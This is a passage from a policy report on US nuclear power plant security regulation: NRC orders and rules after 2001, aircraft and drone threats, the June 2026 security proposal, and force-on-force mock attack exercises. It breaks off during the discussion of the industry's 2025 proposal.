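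The majority also thought it plausible that federal agencies would prevent most air attacks and that the plants' own measures would limit the harm from the rest. Quoting a 2004 decision by another appeals court, Hall wrote that relying on other agencies "is not equivalent to ignoring the risk". But the majority gave the NRC less freedom than the judges in Siegel's case had given the AEC. In a footnote, the majority explained that the NRC could no longer ignore sabotage, because the agency had since made threat standards part of adequate protection and Congress had ordered it to revise them.

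Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on aircraft. He accepted that public and private responsibility could be divided by what guards could reasonably do. But he pointed out that every study in the public record, including some the NRC had commissioned, warned that some nuclear facilities might not withstand an airliner. The NRC had not mentioned these studies and relied instead on its own secret ones, which it had not shown to the judges, even in private. Thomas also asked why the NRC required barriers against truck bombs but would not consider them against aircraft.

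Thomas had the better argument about the shields. Whether guards can fight an aircraft is a sensible test for deciding what guards must do, but a company could build a steel shield, which needs no guards. The shields might not have worked or been worth their cost, and the NRC may have been right that damage-limitation plans were enough, though it gave little public evidence for this. The majority asked only whether the NRC's decision was arbitrary or unlawful, so the ruling is weak evidence that the plants were well protected.

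### Protection above the line

The NRC's case for leaving defense against air attack to others depends on the measures they take. Its 2007 rule listed reinforced cockpit doors, more air marshals, better passenger screening and checks against "no-fly" lists. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls US airspace, strongly advises pilots not to fly over or loiter near power plants. The FAA and the military had also protected the airspace over particular plants more than once, after threats that seemed credible. NRC staff rehearsed the response to an imminent air attack with every licensee. In March 2006 the agency held an exercise with Homeland Security, the FBI and the military command for North America to clarify who would do what.

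On the ground, plants arrange in advance how local police would help. Licensees do not have to plan for attackers stronger than the standard, but the NRC still expects guards to resist them, with a "graded reduction in effectiveness".

The NRC may now let local police do much more of this work. In June 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its security rules, and its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gives efficiency as the purpose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely entirely on local police, and that guards would no longer have to prevent every attack that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The group has long campaigned for tighter security. If the NRC adopts the rule in that form,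 police could become the main armed defence even against attackers within the standard. NRC staff warned in 1976 that people on site had to hold out until help arrived.

Damage-limitation plans, which the NRC first required by order in 2002, assume that a fire or explosion has already destroyed a large area of the plant, so they do not depend on anyone stopping the attack. The licensee must work out how to keep cooling the reactor core and used fuel, and how to protect the containment building, with equipment it already has or can easily get. These plans are probably the most reliable protection against attacks beyond the operator's duty to defend, because they help whether the damage came from an aircraft, a bomb or an accident.

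Used fuel sits outside the containment building, in pools and dry casks. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2005 that a successful terrorist attack on a storage pool would be difficult but possible. It recommended mixing the hottest fuel with cooler fuel and installing water sprays. Congress gave the NRC $21 million for studies of individual sites.

### The aircraft rule for new designs

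A reactor is easier to protect from aircraft before it is built. In May 2007, when the NRC was preparing a rule on aircraft impacts, the manufacturer Westinghouse proposed lining the concrete containment of its AP1000 reactor with steel plates on both sides.

The final rule, issued in 2009, requires applicants for new reactors to assess how their design would withstand the impact of a large commercial aircraft, and to use design features that limit the damage with less reliance on operator action. The NRC said the law's standard of adequate protection did not require this, and presented the rule as an additional margin of safety. It therefore never applied the rule to the reactors already running, which were the ones the petitioners were worried about.

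The same classification later made the rule easy to drop. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to put expiry dates on certain regulations. The NRC included the aircraft rule in its list that December, removed it in January after objections from private citizens, state agencies and an academic organisation, and put it back in April 2026. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the requirement expires on April 8, 2027, unless the agency extends it after asking for comments on its costs and benefits. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* reported that the aircraft rule attracted more attention than any other on the list.

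The NRC wrote that the president's order left it no discretion over whether to issue an expiry rule. But it also wrote that the order exempted regulations that set requirements for licensees, such as the aircraft rule. The NRC included the aircraft rule anyway because it considered the rule outdated and so within the order's "spirit and intent".

The NRC's reasons for calling the rule outdated vary in strength. It is true that the agency never quantified the benefits in 2009 and described the main one as an "improvement in knowledge". The agency also argued that other regulations now serve the same purpose, though it conceded that the objectives differ slightly. Its siting rules concern aircraft accidents, and damage-limitation plans cover what staff do after an impact, not how engineers design the building. Its new licensing rules for advanced reactors do require a comprehensive risk assessment,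 but applicants can still use the older rules, which are less demanding on this point.

The NRC also said that airliners had become harder to hijack since 2009, partly because of hardened cockpits. But it had already listed reinforced cockpit doors in its 2007 rule as one of the improvements, so that change was not new. Better airport security may still have lowered the risk.

If the rule lapses, owners of plants that complied with it could alter their aircraft protection under the NRC's general process for design changes, without having to meet the specific criteria that now apply.

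### Terrorism in environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions and let the public comment. Opponents of nuclear projects saw the law as another way to bring up attacks that the NRC would not discuss in licensing hearings. The NRC refused to include terrorism in these studies, arguing that an attack was too speculative and too remote from its decision to issue a licence, and that sensitive security matters did not belong in a public process.

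San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace challenged this refusal over a storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In June 2006 the Ninth Circuit rejected the group's claims under the Atomic Energy Act but agreed with it on the environmental law, according to Mondaq's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The judges noted that the NRC's efforts to prepare for attacks were hard to reconcile with its position that the risk was too small to study.

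The NRC issued a new study for Diablo Canyon in May 2007 but left terrorism out of other recent environmental studies, according to Holt and Andrews. New Jersey then asked the NRC to consider terrorism when Oyster Creek's operator applied to renew the reactor's licence. The Third Circuit ruled against the state in March 2009. It read Supreme Court precedent as requiring a close causal link between an agency's decision and the harm, much as in a lawsuit for damages, and found a terrorist attack too far removed from licence renewal.

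The NRC's duty to study terrorism depends on where a project is. The NRC considers the environmental effects of attacks for projects in the Ninth Circuit, which covers several western states, but not elsewhere. In its 2009 decision on aircraft, the Ninth Circuit avoided the issue because the petitioners had not shown that the new threat standard would harm the environment.

Both courts took reasonable positions. A terrorist's choice comes between the licence and the damage, but the same is true of the attacks that the NRC makes licensees prepare for. An environmental study would not force anyone to build a shield, so it would probably have little practical effect on security. It would still be useful because the agency would have to describe publicly what a successful attack could do, including one beyond the design basis threat.

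### Drones

The NRC's division of responsibility is fairly easy to justify for airliners, because federal agencies screen passengers, monitor airspace and operate fighter aircraft. It is less clear who is responsible for stopping small drones.

In 2019, after a two-year review, the NRC decided not to require power plants, or the fuel plants that hold material for weapons, to defend against drones. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* (2019) that this would leave plants unprepared for new capabilities drones could give saboteurs or thieves.

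According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission fact sheet, power plants have had to report drones over their sites to the NRC, the FAA, the FBI and local police since 2024. Since late 2019 the industry has also worked with DOE and the FAA to restrict drone flights over certain plants. Guards have no authority to intercept drones or shoot them down, but the NRC says the plants themselves are "inherently secure and robust".

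Plant operators filed 67 reports of drones over or near nuclear sites between February 2024 and March 2026, according to records the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released that October (Moltzen, 2026, *NRC Records*). A sighting is not an attack, some observers may have been mistaken, and mandatory reporting increases the count. But the agency's log shows how little anyone finds out about these drones. In typical entries from late 2025 and early 2026, staff saw a drone and contacted the police, the FBI and the FAA, or tried to, and the drone flew away. The log lists these cases as "unresolved", awaiting review by the agency's intelligence branch.

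The FAA may soon have a better way to keep ordinary drones away. A 2016 law required it to create a process for restricting drones near certain sites. The process it proposed in 2026 would let site owners apply to prohibit or limit flights near their facilities, according to the National Law Review. The FAA took comments until July 6, according to the American Public Power Association. Restrictions would discourage hobbyists and make the remaining flights more suspicious, but a saboteur would ignore them.

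The NRC's arguments about airliners apply only partly to drones. A company cannot reasonably operate anti-aircraft missiles, and shooting down an airliner could kill people on the ground. Stopping a small drone does not always require military weapons, so the main obstacle may be the guards' lack of legal authority, which Congress could change. The NRC allowed for such a change in 2007, when it wrote that guards might gain better means of response and that it could then reasonably expect more of them. Since its 2019 decision, the NRC has required plants to report drones, but guards still cannot stop them.

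## From emergency orders to permanent rules for power plants

The NRC can add to a licensee's security duties by writing a rule or by issuing an order. A rule applies to every licensee of a given kind and usually takes years to write. An order binds only the licensees it names, and it can take effect the day the agency signs it. After September 11 the NRC tightened security at power plants mostly through orders, and it took until 2009 to write most of those requirements into its regulations. In June 2026 it proposed to loosen many of them.

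### How an immediately effective order works

An order changes the terms of a licence. If the NRC finds that public health, safety or the public interest requires it, the change takes effect before anyone can object. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses (Effective Immediately)*, signed on February 25, 2002 by Samuel Collins, the director of its reactor office, was the first such order to power plants after the September 11 attacks. The licensees it listed had to comply even where a regulation or their own licence conflicted with the order, unless their security plans were already stricter.

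Each licensee had 20 days to send the NRC a schedule for carrying out the measures. In that time it could also explain why it was unable to carry out a measure, why its site did not need the measure, or why the measure would break another rule. A licensee that thought a measure would make the plant less safe to run had to report this and propose either another way to reach the same goal or a timetable for modifying the plant. For example, a new locked door that keeps out intruders may also delay an operator in an emergency. Collins could relax any condition if a licensee showed good cause.

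A licensee, or anyone else adversely affected by the order, could also request a hearing, but a request did not suspend the order. Only the licensee could ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect, by arguing that the NRC had acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". If nobody requested a hearing or more time within 20 days, the order became final.

These rights were of very little use to the public. The hearing could decide only whether the order should stand, so a neighbour who thought the measures too weak could not have used it to get stronger ones. The measures were in a second attachment, which the NRC withheld as Safeguards Information, so an outsider would have had to explain the harm they caused without being able to read them.

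In a rulemaking, by contrast, the NRC publishes a proposed text, takes comments from anyone and responds to them when it publishes the final version. A rule also covers companies that apply for licences later.

### Five orders in fourteen months

Immediately after the attacks, the NRC advised every power plant to go to its highest level of security, and the plants did so. It then sent advisories describing specific measures, and its security experts audited what plants had done. The agency thought the response had been adequate, but it still issued the February 2002 order to all 104 commercial power reactors. The NRC (2002) explained the next day that the threat had lasted longer than expected and that it wanted the measures to become part of its regulatory system.

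The order made some of the voluntary measures mandatory and added others from a security review the NRC had begun. Plants had to finish the work by August 31, about six months later. The NRC called the measures "interim" and said they would last until the threat changed significantly or the review showed that something else was needed.

A second order, on January 7, 2003, tightened the checks on people who could enter plants. Three more followed on April 29. One limited guards' working hours, another set new standards for their training and qualifications, and the third imposed the tougher design basis threat. Plants had until late October 2004 to prepare their defences for that threat, and the NRC finished approving their revised security plans on October 29.

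Plants added patrols, guard posts and physical barriers. They checked vehicles farther from important buildings, trained and equipped guards better, coordinated more closely with police, and investigated employees' backgrounds more thoroughly. The industry put the cost of its security improvements after September 11 at $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 plant sites then operating.

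Writing orders quickly left some practical problems to fix later. The NRC relaxed its order on guards' hours in July 2003 and again in October, according to its archived list, *Security Orders*. A comment period might have exposed some of these problems first, but guards would have waited longer for any limit on their hours.

The list also shows how hard it is to regulate a whole industry by order. The NRC sent separate orders to closed reactors, enrichment plants, fuel factories, shippers of used fuel and other licensees. It issued general orders for used-fuel storage in October 2002, then added orders for individual sites, including Indian Point and Browns Ferry, until at least June 2006.

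The NRC sorts special nuclear material into three categories, of which Category I is the most useful for a weapon. It issued orders to fuel facilities holding Category I and III material, but wrote no comparable measures for Category II because only research and other non-power reactors were then licensed to hold Category II quantities. For those reactors, it used letters confirming the steps their operators had agreed to take. A company that later wanted to use Category II material would have faced requirements dating from 1979.

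### The 2009 rule

The NRC had told licensees from the start that it intended to replace the orders with a rule. It proposed one in October 2006 and published the final version, *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), on March 27, 2009. By then the agency had gone nearly 30 years without significantly revising its reactor security rules.

The rule turned most of the orders' requirements into general ones that also applied to any new plant. The NRC had already covered the new threat standard in a separate 2007 rule and working hours in a 2008 revision of its fitness-for-duty rules, which also govern drug and alcohol testing.

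The 2009 rule also added requirements to those in the orders. The NRC based these on what it had learned from carrying out the orders, reviewing plants' security plans, inspecting sites and watching mock attacks. Plants now needed two alarm stations with equivalent functions, so that no single act within the threat standard could disable the key functions of both. They also needed uninterruptible backup power for detection equipment and protection against waterborne vehicles.

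The requirements for staff also became stricter. Licensees had to share information with one another about people who had access to their plants. They had to recheck the criminal and credit records of everyone who could enter unescorted, and reassess the psychological fitness of people in certain critical jobs every five years. The access rules now also covered people who could harm a plant electronically.

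The largest addition was a set of cybersecurity requirements. The February 2002 order had included some cyber measures, and the NRC called the new ones "substantial improvements". Each plant had to protect the digital systems it used for safety, security and emergency preparedness against a cyber attack as severe as the one in the threat standard. It had 180 days from the rule's effective date to submit a plan, which the NRC would approve by amending the plant's licence to make it binding. The agency also moved these requirements out of the rule on guards and barriers and into their own section, so that it could later extend them to other kinds of sites.

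Another new section required licensees to check that security changes did not undermine safety, and that other changes at the plant did not undermine security. The requirement partly answered a petition from outside the agency. Under the 2002 order, licensees had to address such conflicts only once, in their 20-day reply, but conflicts can arise whenever a plant installs equipment, closes a door or puts up scaffolding.

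Congress had also authorised the NRC in 2005 to let some licensees' guards use machine guns and other more powerful weapons. The agency first needed the attorney general to approve guidelines. It was still waiting in 2009, so it moved the provisions into a separate rule, which it did not complete until March 2023. Security rules can take this long when they depend on another department and no emergency forces a decision.

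### Seven years before a general rule

Plants operated under the February 2002 order for four years and eight months before the public could comment on a rule to replace it. The final rule came more than seven years after the order, and existing plants had until March 31, 2010 to comply. The wait for public comment was shorter for the threat standard, which the NRC imposed by order in April 2003 and opened to comment in November 2005.

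Acting quickly was justified at first. In the autumn of 2001, the NRC could not wait for three years of consultation, and the voluntary measures might have lapsed as attention faded or costs rose. Waiting to write the permanent rule also improved it, since several of its best requirements came from experience with the orders. But the NRC had approved every plant's revised plan by October 2004 and then took two more years to publish a proposed rule.

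The agency also kept issuing orders during the public process. Its archived list includes an order with an updated adversary characteristic dated March 20, 2006, four months after it proposed the threat rule for public comment. The agency may have had urgent intelligence, but outsiders could not tell.

Inviting public comment three and a half years earlier would probably have helped, even though the NRC would still have kept the sensitive details secret. The NRC received 48 letters on its 2006 proposal, held three public meetings, and changed the proposal in response. For example, commenters pointed out that the requirements on aircraft threats and damage-limitation plans concerned the whole plant and did not belong in a section about the guard force. The NRC agreed, moved them, and wrote more detailed text, on which it invited comments in April 2008. Commenters could see that the requirements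 were poorly organised without access to secret details.

As with the threat standard, the industry had better access than the public, because licensees received the secret attachments and could ask the NRC to change them.

### Executive Order 14300

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Executive Order 14300) required the agency to publish proposals within nine months and final rules within 18. The agency also had to work with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting initiative. On security, the president told the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactors and respond to "credible risks".

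On February 25, 2026, the NRC used the order as a reason to stop work on three other proposed security rules (Nuclear News, *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*, 2026). The oldest, proposed in December 2007 in response to the September 11 attacks, would have strengthened security and material accounting at an underground repository for used fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Another would have set drug, alcohol and fatigue rules for that repository's staff. The third would have let more sites and shippers that handle used fuel apply for stronger weapons.

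These decisions probably did little immediate harm. No repository has opened at Yucca Mountain, and the NRC said no licensee had shown interest in the weapons. The agency can still grant weapons authority by order or licence condition. But the first proposal went unfinished for 18 years, a poor record for a rule the agency had thought necessary because of the 2001 attacks.

Used-fuel storage sites also still depend partly on orders. The NRC's 2026 security proposal would require these sites to keep following any security orders that apply to them, more than 20 years after the agency issued the first of those orders as interim measures.

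### The proposal of June 2026

The NRC sent its security proposal to the White House budget office in May, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *NRC Sends Security Rule Rewrite NPRM to OMB* (2026). It published the proposal on June 26. The proposal covers the defence of reactors, drug testing, background checks, cyber security, storage sites and classified information. It would also reduce drills and loosen some rules on handling security information. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) called it an "omnibus" overhaul.

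The main changes to the defence of power reactors, as the NRC (2026) set them out, are these:

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the defences must prevent | Significant damage to the reactor core, and sabotage of used fuel | A release of radiation above set doses |
| Degree of confidence | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Armed responders at the plant | At least ten | However many the licensee's defence plan needs |
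| Police and other outside forces | Support the plant's own responders | Could replace some of them, or all with the commissioners' approval |
| Reviews of the security programme | At least every 24 months | At intervals that reflect the risk |

The design basis threat would stay the same, and plants would still have to detect, assess, intercept and defeat the attackers it describes. Existing plants could keep their current arrangements without doing anything to comply, or adopt the new options.

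#### From core damage to radiation dose

The proposed dose limits come from the NRC's rules for judging reactor designs and sites. A person at the edge of the land the operator controls around the reactor must not receive more than 25 rem in any two hours after a release begins. The same limit applies at the edge of a wider, thinly populated zone for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. Long-standing rules allow a nuclear worker to receive up to 5 rem a year.

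The NRC argues that some new reactor designs do not have a conventional core, so a goal of preventing core damage makes little sense for them. A dose limit would work for any design and count releases from every source. Existing reactors could meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' objection about Three Mile Island concerns this change. In 1979 part of that reactor's fuel melted, but its containment building prevented a major radioactive release. An attack with the same result would be a serious failure of the plant's defences under the current rule, but might count as acceptable under the new one.

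This objection seems right, especially for existing reactors. Aiming to prevent core damage keeps containment as a backup if the guards fail. A licensee that relied on the dose limit could treat containment as part of its main defence, but it would have to predict how well containment would work at a plant attackers had just damaged. Relying on that prediction is much less certain than keeping the core intact.

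The NRC's reasoning about new designs is also weaker than it looks. In March 2026 it finished separate licensing rules for advanced reactors, with their own flexible security requirements. The June proposal would let companies that apply under the older licensing rules choose those requirements too. The NRC asked commenters whether, given that option, the dose test would offer future licensees any benefit. If it would not, owners of existing plants would have the most to gain from the test.

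#### Plants that could need fewer defences

Licensees that chose the new goal would have to analyse their "target sets", the combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat to cause a release. The NRC would call a target set achievable if the attackers in the threat standard could disable it, nobody could repair or make up for the damage in time, and the resulting dose would exceed the limits.

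A licensee that could show there were no achievable target sets, even without guards, alarms or action by operators, would be exempt from most of the physical security rule. It would still have to protect its computers, screen its staff to some degree and safeguard its nuclear material. A licensee that could show this only by relying on guards or operators would have to make sure those measures worked, but could limit its security programme to them. Any other licensee would need a full security programme.

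This could be a sensible way to regulate a small reactor that attackers could not turn into a serious hazard. It rewards companies for eliminating weaknesses early in the design, and the NRC also wants new applicants to consider safety and security together when designing a plant. But the exemption would depend entirely on an analysis whose details the public could not check, and the attacker capabilities it considers are mostly secret.

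#### What "reasonable" changes

The commissioners decided in October 2016 that "high assurance" in the security rules meant the same in practice as the "reasonable assurance" the agency uses for safety. They added that staff should not apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. The NRC says the new wording makes the rules match that decision.

If the two phrases already mean the same thing, the change has little practical effect, except that inspectors and outside groups could no longer cite the word "high" as a reason to expect more from security than from safety. There is a case for expecting more, because attackers choose where to strike.

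#### Guards and police

Until the 2009 rule set a fixed minimum of ten responders, the NRC could accept as few as five guards. Critics said five was too few, and industry representatives answered that plants employed more than 5,000 guards, about 75 per site across all shifts.

The NRC now argues that each licensee should work out how many responders its own defence needs. That is reasonable as long as the threat standard remains demanding and the agency tests plants against it. But a minimum number of responders protects against a licensee or inspector overestimating how much a camera or barrier can do.

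The option to rely on police is the most disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that police have other emergencies to handle, could arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. Its statement did not mention that a plant would need the commissioners' approval before relying entirely on outside responders, though not before relying on them partly. The NRC expects its new alternatives to suit mainly reactors that have built-in security and are not cooled by ordinary water, which would exclude every large power reactor now running in the United States.

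The NRC estimates that the rule would save a net $561 million over 30 years with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. Almost all of this would go to the industry. The total is $45 million to $52 million a year, or less than $1 million per plant site, including savings from changes such as fewer drug tests. This would pay for only a handful of guards at each site. Either the NRC expects few existing plants to dismiss their armed responders, or its estimate leaves out the largest saving the rule would allow.

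Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence when he claims that the rule's clear objective is to let owners slash spending on security. The group's point about what the rule would permit is better supported, since a company under financial pressure in ten years could use options that few want today.

### The argument over detailed rules

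In the NRC's (2026) announcement of the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the security rules had reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Some of the examples support him. The current rule sets a minimum level of lighting so that people can see intruders, although modern sensors can work better in the dark. Licensees have never used the special procedure for reporting cyber incidents, because they report through other channels. NRC staff have found that rechecking employees' credit histories adds little to criminal checks and colleagues' observations.

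Experience gives less support for other changes. The NRC would remove the fixed 40 hours of on-the-job training for guards and the required written exams, and let licensees decide how much training each job needs. It justifies several reductions by citing the good record of existing plants, but the reductions would also apply to new companies with no record. The agency asked commenters whether it should limit the changes for that reason.

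The proposal would also reverse some of the 2009 additions. Licensees would no longer have to recheck credit histories, and the NRC would replace the separate section on conflicts between safety and security with a short general requirement. Details would move into guidance, which licensees do not have to follow.

Rules that set a goal and let the company choose how to meet it need capable inspectors, because checking for a required fence or light is no longer enough. The NRC says it would verify existing plants' changes through inspection. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it has cut the resources for some routine security inspections by more than half and given some of the work to inspectors based at the plants, who lack specialised security training. If so, the agency is reducing its ability to inspect while making inspections more important. Plants now have a common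 threat standard, which they lacked in 1976, but removing detailed requirements would again make inspectors more dependent on each plant's own plan.

The proposal would loosen some rules, but it would also fill the gap that the post-2001 orders left for Category II material. Many of the small reactors that companies now want to build would use uranium in this category, which is more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. Sites holding Category II material would have to detect theft promptly, delay thieves trying to take large amounts, and plan for equipment failures. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed this part of the proposal.

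Storage sites for used fuel that are separate from an operating reactor could choose lighter requirements written for storage, and would then no longer have to defend against the design basis threat. The NRC reasons that heavy casks hold the fuel securely and that these sites have no working reactor to sabotage.

### Thirty days for comments

The public had about a month, until July 27, 2026, to comment on the proposal, which was 253 pages long and came with 15 draft guidance documents. In 2006 the NRC allowed 75 days for comments on its power plant rule, then extended the period to five months. The agency held an online meeting about the new proposal on July 13, but it also held meetings on two other large proposals that week (Nuclear News, *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*, 2026).

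The NRC had a better reason to hurry in 2002, when it feared another attack and made plants safer before consulting the public. In 2026 the deadline came from the president, and the agency's stated aim was efficiency. Existing plants were already meeting the rules it wanted to change, so a longer comment period would have delayed savings without reducing anyone's protection. The NRC also said in the proposal that, while working on the rule, it would give lower priority to orders and other actions that might affect when the new requirements take effect.

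Even so, the NRC missed the president's deadlines. It published the proposal four months late. The final security rule was due by November 23, 2026, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the agency's own schedule, listed it for January 12, 2027. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule, on reusing government test data, was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the order. The security rule was therefore still a proposal, and the 2009 requirements remained in force. If the NRC adopts the rule as proposed, it will take effect 30 days after publication and licensees will have 180 days to comply.

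## Testing the guards with mock attacks

A security plan describes how a plant's guards would stop an attack, but reading it reveals little about whether they could. When the NRC approved new plans for every power plant in 2004, it gave its reviewers six months and seldom sent them to the sites. GAO read 12 of the 65 draft plans and found that they relied almost entirely on an industry template. None explained where the responding guards would be or how long they would take to reach their positions. Wells (2004) of GAO told Congress in *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants* that the NRC was largely relying on mock attacks to find out whether the plans would work.

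The NRC calls these mock attacks force-on-force exercises. It has run them at power plants since 1991, with breaks in 1998 and after September 11. It also runs them at the two fuel plants that hold enough material for a bomb, where the mock attackers may try to steal material as well as cause damage.

### How the NRC ran an exercise

As of 2025, the last year before a series of changes, an NRC team spent two weeks at each site every three years. In the first week the inspectors toured the site, studied its defences and played out attacks on a model of it. They then wrote scenarios to probe possible weak points, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The mock attackers had the capabilities described in the design basis threat, and their goal was to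 destroy all the equipment in a target set.

The inspectors gave the scenarios to the mock attackers, who wrote a detailed plan for the inspectors to approve and then rehearsed it. The licensee also saw the plan, because it had to prepare the simulations. In the two weeks between the NRC's visits, the licensee could challenge anything it considered unrealistic, too vague or beyond the threat standard. Some of the plant's staff therefore knew the plan in advance, although the guards taking part were not supposed to.

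During the second week on site, the plant kept its normal guards on duty and used a separate group as the defenders. Both sides fired blanks and used laser equipment that registered hits. Controllers watched the participants, and the NRC's inspectors judged the result. They called an exercise "effective" if the guards protected the target set, "marginal" if the attackers simulated destroying only part of it, and "ineffective" if the attackers simulated destroying all of it. If a problem with the exercise itself made it impossible to tell who had won, they called it "indeterminate".

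The NEI, the industry's trade association, managed one team of attackers, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra managed another, according to a background paper NRC staff wrote for the commissioners. The NRC did not employ the attackers, but its inspectors and the military advisers supervised both teams. The NRC also supplied the laser equipment, which met a DOE standard.

An ineffective exercise counted as a failure of the plant's defence, but the regulatory consequences were mild. The NRC rated every ineffective exercise between 2018 and 2025 "Green", the lowest of its four levels of significance. The licensee had to correct the weakness and take any temporary measures the NRC thought necessary.

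### The first programme and David Orrik's dissent

In the programme that began in 1991, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating by 1998. Guards at 27 of the 57 (47 percent) failed to stop mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, according to Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lyman adds that the owners had strengthened their security before the tests. Wells's testimony supports this, since it shows that the NRC did not ban temporarily adding guards for an exercise until 2000.

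This rate is not the chance that a real attack would have succeeded. The NRC chose the scenarios and had help from contractors with special forces experience, so its attackers may have been better prepared than most terrorists. But the plants had warning and time to prepare, which real attackers would not have given them.

The industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the agency cancelled it in the summer of 1998. Captain David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal internal dissent that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to reverse the decision. The dissenters then went to the press, and the publicity forced the NRC to restore the programme while it worked on new regulations for testing.

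The NEI proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. In a second dissent, Orrik called this a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman writes that the NRC was on course to adopt the industry's plan until the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. He has campaigned against the industry on this issue for more than 20 years and admired Orrik, so his account of people's motives is partisan.

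The NRC suspended the exercises after September 11 because it thought mock attacks were unsafe while guards were on high alert, and because it needed its inspectors elsewhere. It ran 15 trial exercises in 2003 and some transitional ones in 2004, most of them at plants that volunteered. The full programme restarted in November 2004. It visited each site every three years instead of every eight, and used the tougher threat standard of 2003.

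### The dispute over who should play the attackers

GAO had recommended in 2003 that the NRC use attackers trained in terrorist tactics. The NRC agreed, but let the NEI set up the team. The NEI chose a company that already supplied the guards at about half the sites the team would test. Wells said this raised questions about the team's independence. The company would often have been testing its own employees, and it could have lost a customer if its attackers won convincingly.

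The company, which Wells did not name, had also just been in trouble over similar tests. In June 2003 its guards at a DOE site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, scored unusually well against a mock attack. DOE's inspector general found signs that they might have cheated in that test and in many others since the mid-1980s. The guards had allegedly studied the attack plans beforehand, disabled the laser sensors that showed when they had been shot, and put extra people on duty. These were allegations about a government site, but they show several ways to distort an exercise, most of which an observer on the day could easily miss.

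The NRC has never fully separated the mock attackers from the industry. In 2019 the commissioners considered long-term alternatives to the NEI's team and chose to allow additional teams managed by the industry, subject to the NRC's approval.

### What Congress required in 2005

Congress made the exercises a legal requirement in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added Section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. At least once every three years, the NRC must conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The NRC must also mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results, "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate". It must report the results to Congress every year in classified and unclassified versions.

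### The three inspections GAO watched

While Congress was debating the law, GAO's auditors observed three of the new programme's inspections at two sites. At one site the mock attackers got inside the fenced, guarded area around the plant in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. Nobody was certain whether the guards had "killed" them first. Some of the laser equipment had not worked properly, and some of the controllers were volunteers from the plant's staff with no security background.

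GAO judged the site's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". The NRC had the licensee install more equipment immediately, kept inspectors there until it was in place and scheduled another inspection. The licensee told the auditors that it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months. It then defended the site successfully. This case is the best public evidence of the exercises' value, because the site's defences had looked impressive to the auditors and resembled those they had seen at other plants.

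The auditors also saw how easily information about an exercise could leak. During one of the safety walks that staff took around the site before each exercise, a plant employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position. Many people knew the scenarios, though they had signed a promise not to disclose them. The attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period for the exercise began, so guards could guess roughly when to expect them.

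GAO did not establish that any guard had used this information. The NRC told its inspectors to watch for signs of advance knowledge and changed the procedure for safety checks.

Another weakness, harder to fix, was that an exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so a plant with strong outer defences might never have its inner ones tested. The NEI itself suggested letting the attackers continue through each layer. NRC officials thought the idea worth considering but did not yet know how to do it.

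### Failures since 2018

Plants now fail much less often. Of the 33 exercises the NRC ran in 2025, it rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. From 2018 to 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year. Assuming 18 inspections a year, as in 2025, that is a failure rate of about 6 percent per inspection. Lyman puts the rate at 5 to 10 percent of plants a year and agrees that security has improved significantly since the 1990s.

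The improvement is probably real, since the attackers in the threat standard are now more numerous and better armed than in 1998. But part of it may come from changes in the test. The NRC ran three exercises per inspection when it restarted the programme and two from about 2014, which gave weak plants fewer chances to fail.

The remaining failures matter because other inspections might miss the same problems. The NRC staff concluded in a background paper for the commissioners that exercises still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable" in plans and other documents, even at sites the agency has tested many times.

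### The staff's proposal

In July 2025 the NEI asked the NRC to stop running exercises at power plants and let licensees run them instead. In September the NEI wrote that, if the NRC refused, it would support having the NRC set the main conditions and the licensee write the detailed scenario.

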